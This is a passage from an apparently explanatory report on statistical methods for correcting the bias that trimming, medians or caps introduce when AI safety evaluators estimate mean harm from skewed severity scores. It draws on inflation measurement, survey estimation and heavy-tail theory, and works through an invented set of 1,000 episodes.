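A formula can correct the bias from trimming if the evaluator knows how the deleted scores relate to the ones that remain. Economists know this relationship roughly for inflation because they have decades of untrimmed price data. In most harm data, the remaining scores are nearly all zeros, so evaluators can infer little about the deleted scores from them. Formulas that work elsewhere can therefore give a figure that is far too low, far too high or zero.

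### Multiplying by a constant

The median of an exponential distribution is ln 2, or about 0.693, times the mean, so dividing the median by 0.693 recovers the mean. *Robust estimation of the mean with bounded relative standard deviation* (2019) gives an example with a mean of 2 and a median of 1.386. The correction also works well on a large sample. NIST's 10,000 exponential numbers had a median of 0.684, and dividing it by 0.693 gives 0.987, close to their mean of 1.001.

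A trimmed mean needs a different constant. If a statistician deletes a share p from each end of exponential data with a mean of 1, the average of the rest approaches

[(1 − p)(1 − ln(1 − p)) − p(1 − ln p)] / (1 − 2p)

*Improved subsample-and-aggregate via the private modified winsorized mean* (2025) uses the exponential distribution to prove that a trimmed mean can miss the true mean however large the sample. In this case the trimmed mean converges to a known value, so multiplying by a constant corrects the bias. When the true mean is 1 and p = 5%, the trimmed mean converges to 0.888, so the correction factor is 1.126. Trimming only the top 1% requires a factor of 1.049.

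All these constants were calculated for exponential data. The table shows the effect of dividing the median by 0.693 when the data have another distribution. The Pareto distributions again have a minimum of 1.

| Distribution | Mean | Median | Median / 0.693 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, mean 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.44 | +44% |
| Pareto, a = 3 | 1.5 | 1.26 | 1.82 | +21% |
| Pareto, a = 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 2.04 | +2% |
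| Pareto, a = 1.5 | 3 | 1.59 | 2.29 | −24% |
| Pareto, a = 1.2 | 6 | 1.78 | 2.57 | −57% |

The near match at a = 2 is a coincidence. The corrected figure understates the mean more as the tail gets heavier, and for some distributions no constant is large enough to correct the bias. For instance, the 2019 paper's other example, the absolute value of a Cauchy variable, has a median of 1 and an infinite mean.

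More elaborate formulas can handle a range of distributions. *Robust estimations from distribution structures* (2024) combines robust estimates of the centre using a constant of about 0.103, derived from the exponential distribution. It reports tiny errors for distributions whose skewness lies between that of symmetric and exponential data.

A simpler formula of this kind starts with the mean after trimming 5% from each end and adds 0.577 times the gap between that mean and the median. In symmetric data the gap is zero, so the trimmed mean stays the same. In exponential data the formula gives exactly the true mean. But for the Pareto distribution with a = 1.5, it gives 2.32 instead of 3, which is 23% too low and hardly better than the single constant.

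Both formulas fail completely on the invented set of 1,000 episodes. The median is 0, and so is the mean after trimming 5% from the top or from both ends. The gap between them is therefore also 0, and multiplying any of these values by a constant still gives 0.

A 1% trim from the top leaves a mean of 0.0202, so there is at least something to multiply. The exponential constant of 1.049 raises it to 0.021, still 87% below the true 0.165. That constant assumes that every episode does some harm. If only some do, the right constant depends on how many, even when the severities of the harmful episodes really are exponential:

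| Share of episodes with any harm | Constant needed after trimming the top 1% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.05 |
| 10% | 1.5 |
| 3% | 3.3 |
| 2% | 6.5 |
| 1.5% | 16 |
| 1% or less | none |

An evaluator could count the harmful episodes before trimming and use that count to choose the constant. With 3% of episodes harmful, this gives 3.3 × 0.0202 = 0.067, which is still 60% too low because the severities in the example have a heavier tail than an exponential distribution.

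Multiplying every model's trimmed mean by the same constant also can't correct a reversed ranking. In the earlier comparison, a 1% trim made model B, which produced these 1,000 episodes, look safer than model A, which caused only mild harm. B would still look safer after the multiplication. To restore the true means, the evaluator would have to multiply B's trimmed mean by 8.2 and A's by 1.1, and would need the untrimmed means to calculate those factors.

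### Unequal trimming in inflation statistics

Central banks have long had a version of this problem. Inflation in the US personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index is a weighted average of price changes in about 180 categories of goods and services. Every month a few categories have extreme changes. *Extending the Range of Robust PCE Inflation Measures* (Ocampo, Schoenle and Smith, 2023) lists eggs, vegetables and gasoline among the usual ones. The Federal Reserve Banks of Dallas and Cleveland, which are part of the US central bank, publish inflation figures that leave out the extremes. Dallas uses a trimmed mean and Cleveland uses a median.

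Economists trim extreme price changes because they regard most of them as temporary and want to measure the underlying trend. They still want trimmed inflation to agree over the long run with headline inflation, which includes every category, so they have to correct for skew.

Price changes have usually been skewed in the opposite direction from harm scores. Some goods get steadily cheaper, which gives the distribution a long lower tail and puts its mean below its median. Trimming equally from both ends would therefore overstate inflation. Atkinson, Dolmas and Zarutskie explain in *Skewness warrants caution as Trimmed Mean PCE inflation eases* that the Dallas Fed compensates by trimming more from the top. It removes the 24% of spending with the lowest price changes and the 31% with the highest, then averages the rest. The bank chose those percentages because the resulting average best matched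 the medium-term trend in headline inflation from 1977 to 2009.

An evaluator could adjust harm scores in the same way, but the percentages would be absurd. Trimming the top 1% of the 1,000 episodes leaves a total severity of 20. To bring the mean back to 0.165, the evaluator would also have to delete 869 of the 970 harmless episodes, leaving 121 episodes in total. Those percentages would suit only this set of scores. Applied to model A, which has 100 mild episodes, they would give a mean of 90/121, or 0.74, more than seven times the true figure.

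### Correcting for measured skewness

A fixed pair of percentages corrects only for the average skew. *Adjusting Median and Trimmed-Mean Inflation Rates for Bias Based on Skewness*, a 2022 Cleveland Fed paper by Robert Rich, Randal Verbrugge and Saeed Zaman, describes a correction that changes with the data.

They first measured the bias. For each month, they subtracted headline inflation from the median or trimmed-mean figure. They then averaged these gaps over a 36-month window centred on that month, leaving out the highest and lowest gaps.

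Next they measured the skewness of price changes with two statistics that extreme values can't distort. Verbrugge and Zaman (2023), in *Improving Inflation Forecasts Using Robust Measures*, give the common formula, in which P₅₀ is the median and the other two are an upper and a lower percentile:

skewness = (P_upper + P_lower − 2·P₅₀) / (P_upper − P_lower)

Bowley skewness uses the 75th and 25th percentiles, and Kelly skewness uses the 90th and 10th. Both lie between −1 and 1, and a positive value means the upper percentile is further from the median than the lower one. Rich, Verbrugge and Zaman averaged the two measures and smoothed the result over the latest 12 months.

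Finally, they fitted a straight line to the data from June 1986 to May 2020:

bias = β₀ + β₁ × skewness

The slope β₁ was clearly negative for both inflation measures, so both were lower relative to headline inflation when skewness was more positive. Skewness explained about 40% to 50% of the variation in the bias. The correction for a new figure was to subtract the bias that the line predicts for the current skewness.

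This mattered in 2021, when the pandemic made the prices of many goods rise sharply and the usual left skew became a right skew. For December 2021, the corrections to the 12-month inflation rates were:

| Measure | Before | Correction | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 3.61% | +0.14 points | 3.75% |
| Trimmed mean | 3.05% | +0.34 points | 3.39% |

The Cleveland Fed summarises these as understatements of about 15 and 35 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The trimmed mean needed the larger correction because the Dallas method deletes more from the top, where the long tail is. For the consumer price index, a separate measure of US inflation, the corrections were much larger, at 95 to 115 basis points.

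The method was workable because the extreme values were still available. The researchers had headline inflation, which includes those values, for all 408 months in the regression, so they could see how far the median and trimmed mean had been off. They needed the correction only because a single month's headline figure is a noisy measure of the trend.

An AI evaluator would need a similar record of earlier evaluations with every score kept. Each of those evaluations would also be noisy, since the ordinary mean of 1,000 episodes like those in the example has a typical error of 0.102. Averaging 36 such evaluations would reduce this to 0.017, about a tenth of the true mean, but only if the model's behaviour stayed the same throughout. In that case, the evaluator could use the average of the 36 untrimmed means and wouldn't need a correction.

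The Cleveland procedure also leaves out the largest gaps, which makes sense when they are noise. If an evaluator copied this step, the correction would be too small, because the largest gap between trimmed and untrimmed harm in a set of evaluations comes from the evaluation with the worst episodes.

The skewness statistics don't work for these scores either. Verbrugge and Zaman point out that the Bowley version leaves out the outer 25% of the data at each end and the Kelly version the outer 10%. When 97% of episodes score 0, all the percentiles in both formulas are 0, and the result is 0/0. The conventional measure of skewness, the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation, can be calculated. It is about 30 for all 1,000 episodes, but about 14 without the one episode of severity 100. A correction based on it would therefore depend heavily on the score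 that trimming was supposed to neutralise.

### When the skew changes

The Dallas figure shows how a correction can fail after its calibration period. *Alternative Trimmed Mean PCE inflation measure better tracked price surge* (2026) reports that headline inflation passed 3% in April 2021, but the trimmed mean didn't until November. For that article, Atkinson, Dolmas and Zarutskie recalculated the trimming percentages with data going back to 1967 instead of 1977.

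The ten extra years included the inflation surges of the 1970s, when price changes often skewed upwards. Adding those years changed the best percentages from 24% and 31% to 19% and 20%. For the 12 months to June 2026, the new percentages gave inflation of 2.6%, while the old ones gave 2.2%. The two versions were almost equally accurate on past data, with typical monthly errors of 0.068 and 0.070 percentage points after the calibration period ended in 2009.

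Ocampo and colleagues found the same pattern across many trimming rules. The best trimming percentages varied widely with the period and the definition of the trend. Many rules had statistically indistinguishable average errors, yet their inflation figures for any given month differed by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. A good average record therefore doesn't show that a correction is right in a particular month.

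The problem returned in 2026. By February the average skewness over 12 months had risen to about zero, probably because of tariffs. Atkinson and colleagues then checked earlier periods of positive skewness since 1960 and found that the trimmed mean, normally a good guide to where headline inflation is going, was almost useless for predicting it. Atkinson nevertheless told Reuters in May that the Dallas Fed had no plans to change its method, because the distortion should disappear as the effect of tariffs fades (Saphir, 2026). The advice in the meantime was to look at many measures.

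The Boston Fed's *Cutting through the Noise* (2026) compared the Dallas Fed's trimmed-mean inflation rate for September 2026, which was 2.3%, with three alternatives: one corrected for bias, one with trimming percentages based on nearly 50 years of data, and one with percentages based on the last ten years. They ranged from 2.3% to 2.5%. Core inflation, which always excludes food and energy, was 3.1%. Even if the corrections are imperfect, they are small compared with the figures they adjust.

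An evaluator has less reason to expect a stable skew. A new model can fail in ways that earlier models did not, and finding such failures is a main purpose of safety testing. Suppose earlier models caused only mild harm, so that multiplying by about 1.1 corrected for a 1% trim, as for model A. If the next model is B, the same factor only raises 0.020 to 0.022, so the correction fails for the model with the larger error. Inflation economists can at least discover such errors, because they get a new headline inflation figure every month.

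### A skewness correction for blocks of episodes

For the median-of-means estimator, which takes the median of block averages, the correction can be calculated from theory, without past data. Orenstein (2019), in *Robust Mean Estimation with the Bayesian Median of Means*, explains that this estimator is less biased than an ordinary median because averages are distributed more symmetrically than single values, so their median lies closer to the mean. The averages are still somewhat skewed, but the effect of that skew can be calculated.

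Let each block contain m episodes, and let the individual scores have mean μ, standard deviation σ and conventional skewness γ. A block average then has the same mean μ, a standard deviation of σ/√m and a skewness of γ/√m. *Confidence distributions from likelihoods by median bias correction* (2016) finds the median of an estimator with the Cornish–Fisher expansion, a formula for the percentiles of a distribution that is close to a bell curve. To a first approximation it gives

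median ≈ mean − (skewness × standard deviation) / 6

Putting in the values for a block average gives

median of block averages ≈ μ − γσ/(6m)

so the correction is to add γσ/(6m).

For yes/no harm with a true rate p, the two quantities are

σ = √(p(1 − p))

γ = (1 − 2p) / √(p(1 − p))

Their product is 1 − 2p, so the correction is (1 − 2p)/(6m). When harm is rare, this is about 1/(6m) and barely depends on the harm rate. With blocks of 100 episodes, the evaluator adds about 1/600, or 0.17 percentage points, to the result for every model with rare harm.

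With a true rate of 0.5%, about 61% of blocks of 100 contain no harmful episode. With a rate of 0.1%, about 90% contain none. Given enough blocks, the median is 0 in both cases, and the corrected estimate is 0.17%:

| True harm rate | Median of block averages, m = 100 | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.17% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 0.17% |
| 0.5% | 0% | 0.17% |
| 1% | 1% | 1.17% |
| 1.5% | 1% | 1.17% |
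| 2.5% | 2% | 2.17% |

The formula gives the same corrected figure, about 0.17%, whether a model's true harm rate is zero, 0.1% or 0.5%. That figure is two thirds too high for a rate of 0.1% and two thirds too low for a rate of 0.5%.

Adding a sixth of a percentage point to the median makes more sense at higher rates. A block of 100 can only contain a whole number of harmful episodes, so the median can only be a whole percentage. True rates from about 1.67% to 2.67% all give a median of 2%, and the middle of that range is 2.17%. The correction therefore removes the bias on average across the range, but makes the estimate worse when the true rate is exactly 2%. A median of 0 can come from any true rate between 0% and 0.69%, and adding a fixed number can't show which.

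The approximation fails when most block averages are zero, because their distribution is then far from a bell curve. *Distributed Statistical Estimation and Rates of Convergence in Normal Approximation* (2017) gives an error bound for median-of-means that includes a term for the bias from asymmetry. For rare yes/no harm, this term is about 1.43/m, regardless of the harm rate. At m = 100 that is 1.4 percentage points, almost three times a harm rate of 0.5%.

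Larger blocks help only if there are enough episodes to fill them. At a harm rate of 0.1%, each block needs at least 693 episodes for the median of the block averages to be above zero. An evaluator with 1,000 episodes could fill only one such block, so the median would just be that block's average.

With graded severity scores, the formula has the opposite problem and overcorrects. When the 1,000 episodes are split into 25 blocks of 40, as before, the median block mean is usually 0.025. The product γσ for these scores is about 96, so the correction is 96/240, or 0.40. The corrected estimate is 0.425, more than two and a half times the true mean.

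Nearly all of that correction comes from the episode of severity 100. When one score H is far larger than the rest, γσ is close to H, so the correction is about H/(6m). The same score adds H/n to the ordinary mean of n episodes, and H/(6m) is larger than H/n when there are more than six blocks. In this example, the extreme score moves the correction about four times as much as it moves the ordinary mean, which defeats the purpose of a robust estimator.

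Orenstein uses the one-sixth rule in reverse, to lower the mean deliberately. A smoothed version of median-of-means is approximately

ordinary mean − (s × skewness) / (3(n + 2))

at the recommended setting, where s is the sample's standard deviation. For the 1,000 episodes this gives 0.165 − 0.032 = 0.133. The lower figure is meant to reduce the variance. In a simulation with 1,000 skewed values, it had a smaller mean squared error than the ordinary mean in all 30 settings. An evaluator who corrected its bias by adding the subtracted term back would be left with the ordinary mean.

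### Adding back what trimming removed

The same thing happens with trimming, where the exact correction is simple arithmetic. If a share α of the episodes was deleted, then

mean = (1 − α) × trimmed mean + α × average of the deleted scores

A 1% trim of the 1,000 episodes deletes the 100, four 10s and five 1s. These ten scores add up to 145 and average 14.5, so

0.99 × 0.0202 + 0.01 × 14.5 = 0.165

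A similar formula corrects the winsorised mean. This mean already includes the ten episodes at severity 1, so the evaluator adds only their excess over 1: 0.030 + 0.01 × (14.5 − 1) = 0.165.

Both formulas work for any distribution, harm rate and share trimmed. But they return the untrimmed mean with all its random error, so removing the bias also removes the lower variance that was the reason for trimming.

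The add-back formula also exposes what other methods assume. Any estimate of mean harm, combined with the trimmed mean, implies an average severity for the deleted episodes:

| Method | Estimate | Implied average of the ten deleted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.020 | 0.02 |
| Trimmed mean × 1.049 | 0.021 | 0.12 |
| Winsorised mean | 0.030 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean × 3.3 | 0.067 | 4.7 |
| Ordinary mean | 0.165 | 14.5 |

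The first two implied averages are impossible. Trimming deletes the highest scores, and some remaining episodes have a severity of 1, so every deleted episode must have scored at least 1. Winsorising assumes the lowest possible value. The factor of 3.3 gives a possible value, but the factor comes from an exponential distribution, which these severities don't follow.

The trimmed data alone narrow down the untrimmed mean very little. If the scale stops at 100, the deleted scores average between 1 and 100, so the untrimmed mean lies between 0.03 and 1.02. Using the average deleted score from an earlier evaluation gives a single figure, but it can be badly wrong. With B's average of 14.5, the corrected mean for model A would be 0.235 instead of 0.100, and a model that caused no harm would get 0.145.

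Any correction has to use the severe episodes or assume something about them. If it uses them in full, the result is the ordinary mean. Some methods use them partially, by giving them less weight or fitting a curve to the upper tail. *Heavy Tail Robust Estimation and Inference for Average Treatment Effects* (2024), for instance, trims extreme values and then corrects the result by assuming that the tail follows a power law.

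## Can severe episodes be kept at reduced weight, or replaced by a fitted tail?

Both are possible, but they suit different data. Survey statisticians keep an extreme value but limit its influence on the estimate, which can lower the typical error when a sample contains only one or two severe cases. A fitted tail replaces the extreme values with values predicted by a formula. It needs far more severe cases, usually a hundred or more, and works badly on severity scales with a maximum.

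### A robust fit plus a limited correction

Chambers's 1986 paper, which drew the distinction between representative and non-representative outliers, also proposed an estimator for the representative kind. It starts with a robust fit that describes the ordinary values, then adds back a limited amount for the values that don't fit. Beaumont, Haziza and Ruiz-Gazen, in *A unified approach to robust estimation in finite population sampling*, give the formula for a population total. It is the sum of three parts:

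1. the recorded values of all sampled units
2. the fitted values of all unsampled units
3. the correction, Σ (wᵢ − 1) · sᵢ · ψ((yᵢ − fitᵢ) / sᵢ), taken over the sampled units

Here wᵢ is the number of population units that sampled unit i represents, yᵢ is its value, and sᵢ is a robust measure of spread. The function ψ leaves small residuals unchanged and limits large ones. The usual choice, the Huber function, replaces values above c with c and values below −c with −c.

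With equal weights and a very large population, the estimate of the mean simplifies to

m + (1/n) · Σ s · ψ((xᵢ − m) / s)

where m is a robust centre such as the median. Without a limit, the correction restores the ordinary mean. With a limit of zero, only m is left.

The eight scores used earlier (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 3 and 40) illustrate the steps. Their median is 1, so the residuals are −1 three times, 0 twice, 2 twice, and 39. A common robust measure of spread is 1.48 times the median absolute residual, which is 1 here, so the spread is 1.48.

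| Limit c | Largest residual counts as | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.345 | 2.0 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 1.68 |
| None | 39 | 6 |

The correction addresses an error in what *Outlier Robust Small Domain Estimation Via Bias Correction And Robust Bootstrapping* calls "projective" estimates, which apply the robust fit to every unsampled unit. This in effect assumes that the unsampled part of the population has no outliers, which is wrong if the sampled outliers are representative. *Outlier robust small area estimation* (Chambers, Chandra and colleagues, 2014) likewise warns that robust estimates for small groups can be substantially biased when the outliers have a different mean from the other data, as severe episodes do by definition.

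Welsh and Ronchetti (1998), in *Bias-Calibrated Estimation from Sample Surveys Containing Outliers*, call the added term bias calibration and argue that it is a key idea for estimating population quantities in general, including percentiles as well as totals. Their approach allows a strict limit for the fit, which should describe ordinary units, and a looser one for the correction, which is meant to let outliers count. The small-domain paper uses 1.345 for the fit and 3 for the correction, and notes the drawback that the corrected estimates vary more from sample to sample.

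The standard version fails on the invented set of 1,000 episodes. Because 970 of them score 0, the median and the median distance from it are both 0. The spread is therefore 0, and so is any multiple of it, which makes both the correction and the estimate 0. The evaluator has to set the limit directly in severity points. But with m = 0, the formula is then just the average of the capped scores, so a limit of 10 gives 0.075 and a limit of 50 gives 0.115, as capping did. Chambers's estimator improves on a cap only when the fit is informative, for example if some types of task regularly produce moderate harm.

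The limit also affects estimated harm rates. When the method estimates a whole distribution, it assigns each unsampled unit its fitted value plus one of the limited residuals. With a limit of 50, the estimated distribution puts 0.1% of untested episodes at severity 50 and none at 100. An evaluator who wants the rate of the worst harm should therefore count those episodes directly.

### How much one episode moves the estimate

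Chambers's formula limits residuals that are large compared with the spread. Beaumont and colleagues instead limit the effect of each unit on the final estimate. They measure it by the unit's conditional bias, which is the average error of the estimate over all the samples that contain this unit with this value. For the mean of n independent scores, this is

Bᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / n

and the conditional biases of all the sampled scores add up to the total error of the sample mean. If the true mean is 0.165, the episode of severity 100 contributes about +0.100 to the error, and each harmless episode contributes −0.000165.

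In surveys, the conditional bias also depends on how many units each sampled one represents. Under independent sampling, the conditional bias for an estimated total is (wᵢ − 1)·yᵢ, where yᵢ is the unit's value and wᵢ is the number of units it represents. A unit that is certain to be sampled and represents only itself therefore has no conditional bias, however large its value. These weights matter for AI evaluations that test dangerous tasks more often than users request them. Suppose an episode of severity 100 comes from a task type where each test represents 100 real runs, and an episode of severity 10 comes from one where each test represents 10,000. Their conditional biases are 9,900 and 99,990, so the milder episode has about ten times the influence. A rule that trims by severity would delete the less influential episode.

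The proposed estimator shifts the result by an amount λ, chosen to make the largest remaining conditional bias as small as possible. Adding λ to every Bᵢ moves them all equally, so the best shift puts the highest and the lowest at the same distance from zero:

robust estimate = ordinary estimate − ½ (B_min + B_max)

No one has to choose a tuning constant. *Efficient nonparametric estimation for skewed distributions* (Favre-Martinoz, Haziza and Beaumont, 2021) applies the same principle to the mean of any skewed distribution.

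For the 1,000 episodes, the shift is about −0.050 and the estimate is 0.115. The episode of severity 100 now counts roughly as if it had scored 50. The next table adds the average and typical error over repeated samples, if the shares in the set are the true ones:

| Method | This sample | Average result, 1,000 episodes | Typical error, 1,000 episodes | Typical error, 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
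| Ordinary mean | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.102 | 0.032 |
| Conditional-bias estimator | 0.115 | 0.132 | 0.093 | 0.033 |
| Fixed cap at 50 | 0.115 | 0.115 | 0.074 | 0.053 |

The conditional-bias estimator improves accuracy less than the fixed cap does in the small evaluation, but it barely reduces accuracy in the large one. Its shift shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the random error does. The cap of 50 also had an unfair advantage, since choosing it required knowing the true distribution.

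Beaumont and colleagues tested their estimator on simulated populations in which about 2% of units had values roughly ten times as high as the rest. The last column gives its mean squared error as a percentage of the ordinary estimate's:

| Expected sample size | Expected outliers in the sample | Bias | Relative squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | −15.7% | 55% |
| 20 | 0.4 | −10.2% | 65% |
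| 50 | 1 | −7.5% | 72% |
| 100 | 2 | −4.9% to −5.3% | 88% to 93% |
| 500 | 10 | −1.6% | 100% |

Nearly all the benefit comes when the sample is likely to contain no more than one or two outliers. When it is likely to contain ten, the ordinary estimate is as good. In populations without outliers, the method raised the squared error by at most 7%.

Beaumont and colleagues state that nothing can be done at the estimation stage about influential units that the sample missed. If a sample in the running example contains no episode of severity 100, the ordinary mean is already too low. The estimator lowers that mean slightly more, because it now treats an episode of severity 10 as the most influential.

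### Why the usual limits are too strict for a total

Software for robust regression often sets c to 1.345. When data follow a bell curve, this value keeps about 95% of the efficiency of the ordinary method while protecting against outliers. Zhang, Haziza and Chen (2023), in *Robust Imputation in the Presence of Influential Units in Surveys*, warn that this value can mislead when the aim is to estimate a total.

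They simulated a survey in which half the sampled units didn't answer and a regression filled in the missing values. About 5% of the population were outliers. When these lay on both sides of the regression line, a robust regression with c = 1.345 cut the squared error almost in half and caused no noticeable bias. When they all lay above it, as severe harms do, the result depended on the sample size:

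| Sample size | Bias with c = 1.345 | Squared error compared with ordinary regression |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −12.7% | 75% |
| 200 | −12.7% | 118% |
| 500 | −12.8% | 256% |

As with a fixed cap, the bias doesn't shrink as the sample grows, so a limit that improves the estimate at 100 units makes it much worse at 500. Deleting the outliers before fitting the regression failed in the same way, with squared errors of 156% to 204% at the largest sample size, depending on the cutoff for the standardised residuals.

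Zhang and colleagues conclude that the limit should rise with the sample size. They compared the fixed constant with several adaptive ones, including the conditional-bias rule and a new formula that raises c when the most influential values lie on one side. These are the squared errors for samples of 200, again as a percentage of the ordinary method's:

| Distribution | c = 1.345 | Conditional-bias rule | New adaptive c |
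|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto | 93% | 69% | 54% |
| Fréchet | 102% | 76% | 67% |
| Lognormal | 134% | 94% | 94% |
| Weibull | 141% | 98% | 102% |

The adaptive limits helped a great deal with the two heaviest tails and made little difference elsewhere. The conditional-bias rule was safer than the new formula, but the new formula produced larger improvements where there was more room for improvement.

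The standard constant of 1.345 is even less suitable for harm scores. If an evaluator replaced the robust spread of 0 with the ordinary standard deviation of 3.22, the limit would be 4.3 severity points, and the estimate for the 1,000 episodes would still be 72% below the mean, at 0.047.

### One limit for the total or one for each category

An evaluator may want a harm figure for each category, such as fraud or cyberattacks, as well as an overall figure. Clark, Kokic and Smith studied the equivalent choice for British shops in *A comparison of two robust estimation methods for business surveys*. They built an artificial population of 226,550 retailers from real survey data, multiplied the sales of 0.2% of them by ten, and drew 1,000 series of monthly samples. Each sample had about 4,900 retailers and contained roughly ten extreme values.

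One method limited only high values and the other limited both high and low ones. Clark, Kokic and Smith set the limits from earlier months' data, either to minimise the error in total sales or to minimise it separately in each of six industry groups. The table gives the typical errors and the bias as percentages of the true figures:

| Method | Limits set for | Error in total | Bias in total | Error for pharmacies and cosmetics shops |
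|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | – | 0.87% | −0.04% | 7.47% |
| High values only | Total | 0.80% | −0.39% | 6.83% |
| High values only | Each group | 0.96% | −0.71% | 6.11% |
| High and low values | Total | 0.82% | −0.42% | 6.82% |
| High and low values | Each group | 1.00% | −0.74% | 6.89% |

Setting the limits for the total reduced its error by 8% at best. Setting them separately for each group usually made the group estimates more accurate, but it made the total less accurate than using no limits, because adding the groups cancels some of their random error but none of their downward bias. An evaluator who limits severe scores separately in each harm category and then adds the categories would have the same problem.

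The limits also made the confidence intervals less reliable. With group-level limits, nominal 95% intervals missed the true total 24% of the time for the one-sided method and 29% for the two-sided one, compared with 7% for the untreated estimate. A bootstrap reduced the miss rates only to 19% and 23%. For a safety figure, this may be worse than the bias itself, because readers rely on the interval to judge how far off the estimate could be.

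Estimates of monthly change improved much more. With limits set for the total, their typical error fell from 0.34% to 0.27%, because the two months had similar biases and subtracting one estimate from the other removed most of the bias. This could help an evaluator who tracks one model through small updates. It is less likely to help when comparing two different models, because their severe failures may differ in kind, and then the biases would not cancel.

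### Replacing the removed scores with a Pareto tail

The methods so far use the recorded severe scores at reduced weight. A tail model removes them and fills the gap with a calculated amount. The exact add-back formula needs the average of the removed scores. If scores above a threshold t follow a Pareto distribution with exponent a, that average is t · a/(a − 1), so after removing the k highest of n scores,

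estimated mean = (sum of the remaining scores) / n + (k/n) · t · a/(a − 1)

The exponent a has to be above 1, because a Pareto tail has an infinite mean when a is 1 or less. As a approaches 1, a/(a − 1) grows without limit, so a small error in a can cause a large error in the mean.

Take the Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and a = 1.5, whose true mean is 3, and remove the top 1%. The threshold is 21.5, and the remaining scores contribute 2.35. The rest depends on the exponent that the evaluator assumes:

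| Assumed a | Added for the tail | Estimated mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.32 | 2.68 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 2.78 |
| 1.5 (correct) | 0.65 | 3.00 |
| 1.2 | 1.29 | 3.65 |
| 1.1 | 2.37 | 4.72 |
| 1 or less | infinite | none |

Assuming a = 2 gives a mean that is 7% too low, which is still better than winsorising the top 1% (2.57) or trimming it (2.38). Assuming a = 1.2 gives a mean that is 22% too high. Underestimating the exponent causes larger errors than overestimating it by the same amount.

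Removing fewer scores makes the estimate depend less on the tail model. If the evaluator removes only the top 0.2%, the estimates are 2.87 for a = 2 and 3.38 for a = 1.2, so the gap between them falls from 0.86 to 0.50.

### Estimating the exponent

Peng (2001), in *Estimating the mean of a heavy tailed distribution*, proposed an estimator that takes the exponent from the data. Brahimi, Meraghni and colleagues (2012), in *A Bias-reduced Estimator for the Mean of a Heavy-tailed Distribution*, describe it for scores that can't be negative. The threshold t is the highest score that remains. The exponent comes from the Hill estimator, which averages the logarithms of how many times higher than t the k removed scores are:

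1/a = (1/k) · Σ ln(xᵢ / t)

Peng proved that when a is between 1 and 2, the errors in the resulting estimate of the mean follow a bell curve in large samples. In that range the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, so the usual theory for the ordinary mean doesn't apply.

For exact Pareto data, the standard error of the estimated exponent a is about a/√k, where k is the number of removed scores. With a = 1.5 and ten removed scores, a 95% range for the exponent runs from about 0.6 to 2.4, which includes values below 1, so the data don't rule out an infinite mean. Ruling it out takes about 35 removed scores. With 100, the range narrows to between 1.2 and 1.8, and the estimated mean in the example could still be from 2.84 to 3.65.

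An evaluator fitting the tail to a hundred severe scores needs about 33,000 episodes if 3% of episodes are harmful and the fit uses only the worst tenth of those.

Real tails follow a Pareto curve only approximately, which adds bias. Brahimi and colleagues tested Peng's estimator on a Fréchet distribution, which approaches a Pareto curve far out in the tail. The true mean was 2.68. Across 200 samples, the estimates averaged 3.37 with 500 observations, 3.12 with 1,000 or 2,000, and 2.29 with 3,000. Their version, which also estimates how the distribution departs from a Pareto curve, came closer at every size, with averages of 3.09, 3.00, 2.91 and 2.47. But its nominal 95% intervals contained the true mean in only about 80% of samples with 1,000 observations, and 67% with 500.

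The 1,000 invented episodes show what happens with too few severe scores and a coarse scale:

| Scores removed, k | Estimated a | Estimated mean harm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.30 | 0.174 |
| 4 | 1.74 | 0.129 |
| 5 to 13 | below 1 | none |
| 14 | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| 15 | 1.09 | 0.205 |
| 20 | 1.45 | 0.075 |
| 29 | 2.10 | 0.056 |

Removing 15 scores instead of 14 divides the estimate by five. An evaluator could get almost any answer by choosing k, including one close to the recorded mean of 0.165. The scores take only the values 1, 10 and 100, so there is no smooth tail to fit.

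### Trimming one or two scores and correcting for them

Chaudhuri and Hill developed the idea further in *Heavy Tail Robust Estimation and Inference for Average Treatment Effects*. They estimate the average effect of a treatment from data in which people weren't assigned to it at random. A standard method divides each person's outcome by the probability that they would receive the treatment they got. When that probability is very small, the result is very large, and a few such people can dominate the average.

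Their method removes very few values but uses many more to estimate the tail. In their simulations with 100 to 1,000 observations, it trimmed one or two values and could use up to 64 times as many for the fit. If the chance of exceeding x is d·x⁻ᵃ far out in the tail, the correction for a single heavy tail is approximately

d^(1/a) · a/(a − 1) · (k/n)^(1 − 1/a)

This is the earlier correction, except that the threshold t is the value predicted by the fitted curve, (d·n/k)^(1/a), instead of the score at which trimming stopped. For data with two tails, the method calculates a correction for each tail and subtracts the lower tail's correction from the upper tail's.

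Chaudhuri and Hill prove that the correction is essential only when the distribution is skewed and a is below 2. In that case, the bias from removing even a few values grows without limit relative to the random error as the sample grows. With finite variance, the bias from such light trimming becomes negligible. Scores on a severity scale with a maximum always have finite variance, so they don't need the correction in large evaluations.

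The method also uses the untrimmed mean to choose how many scores to include in the tail fit, keeping the number that brings the corrected mean closest to it. If the plain trimmed mean is closer still, no correction is applied. In a simplified one-sided version, removing the episode of severity 100 from the 1,000 episodes leaves a mean of 0.065. Fitting the tail to the top 15, 16 and 20 scores gives corrected means of 0.218, 0.145 and 0.091, respectively. The method keeps 0.145 because it is closest to the untrimmed mean of 0.165, so the removed episode still strongly influences the result.

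In the simulations, the estimator had little bias and its errors were roughly normal. But the main tests used symmetric data with a true effect of zero, and even the skewed tests used data with two equally heavy tails. Harm scores have only an upper tail, so these results are weak evidence that the correction would work for them.

### Tail estimates from toxicity scores

In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) tested whether the estimated shape of the tail could distinguish language models that have the same average toxicity and the same average in their worst tenth of responses. Zhou wasn't correcting a mean, but any tail correction needs the same estimate of shape, so errors in that estimate matter here too.

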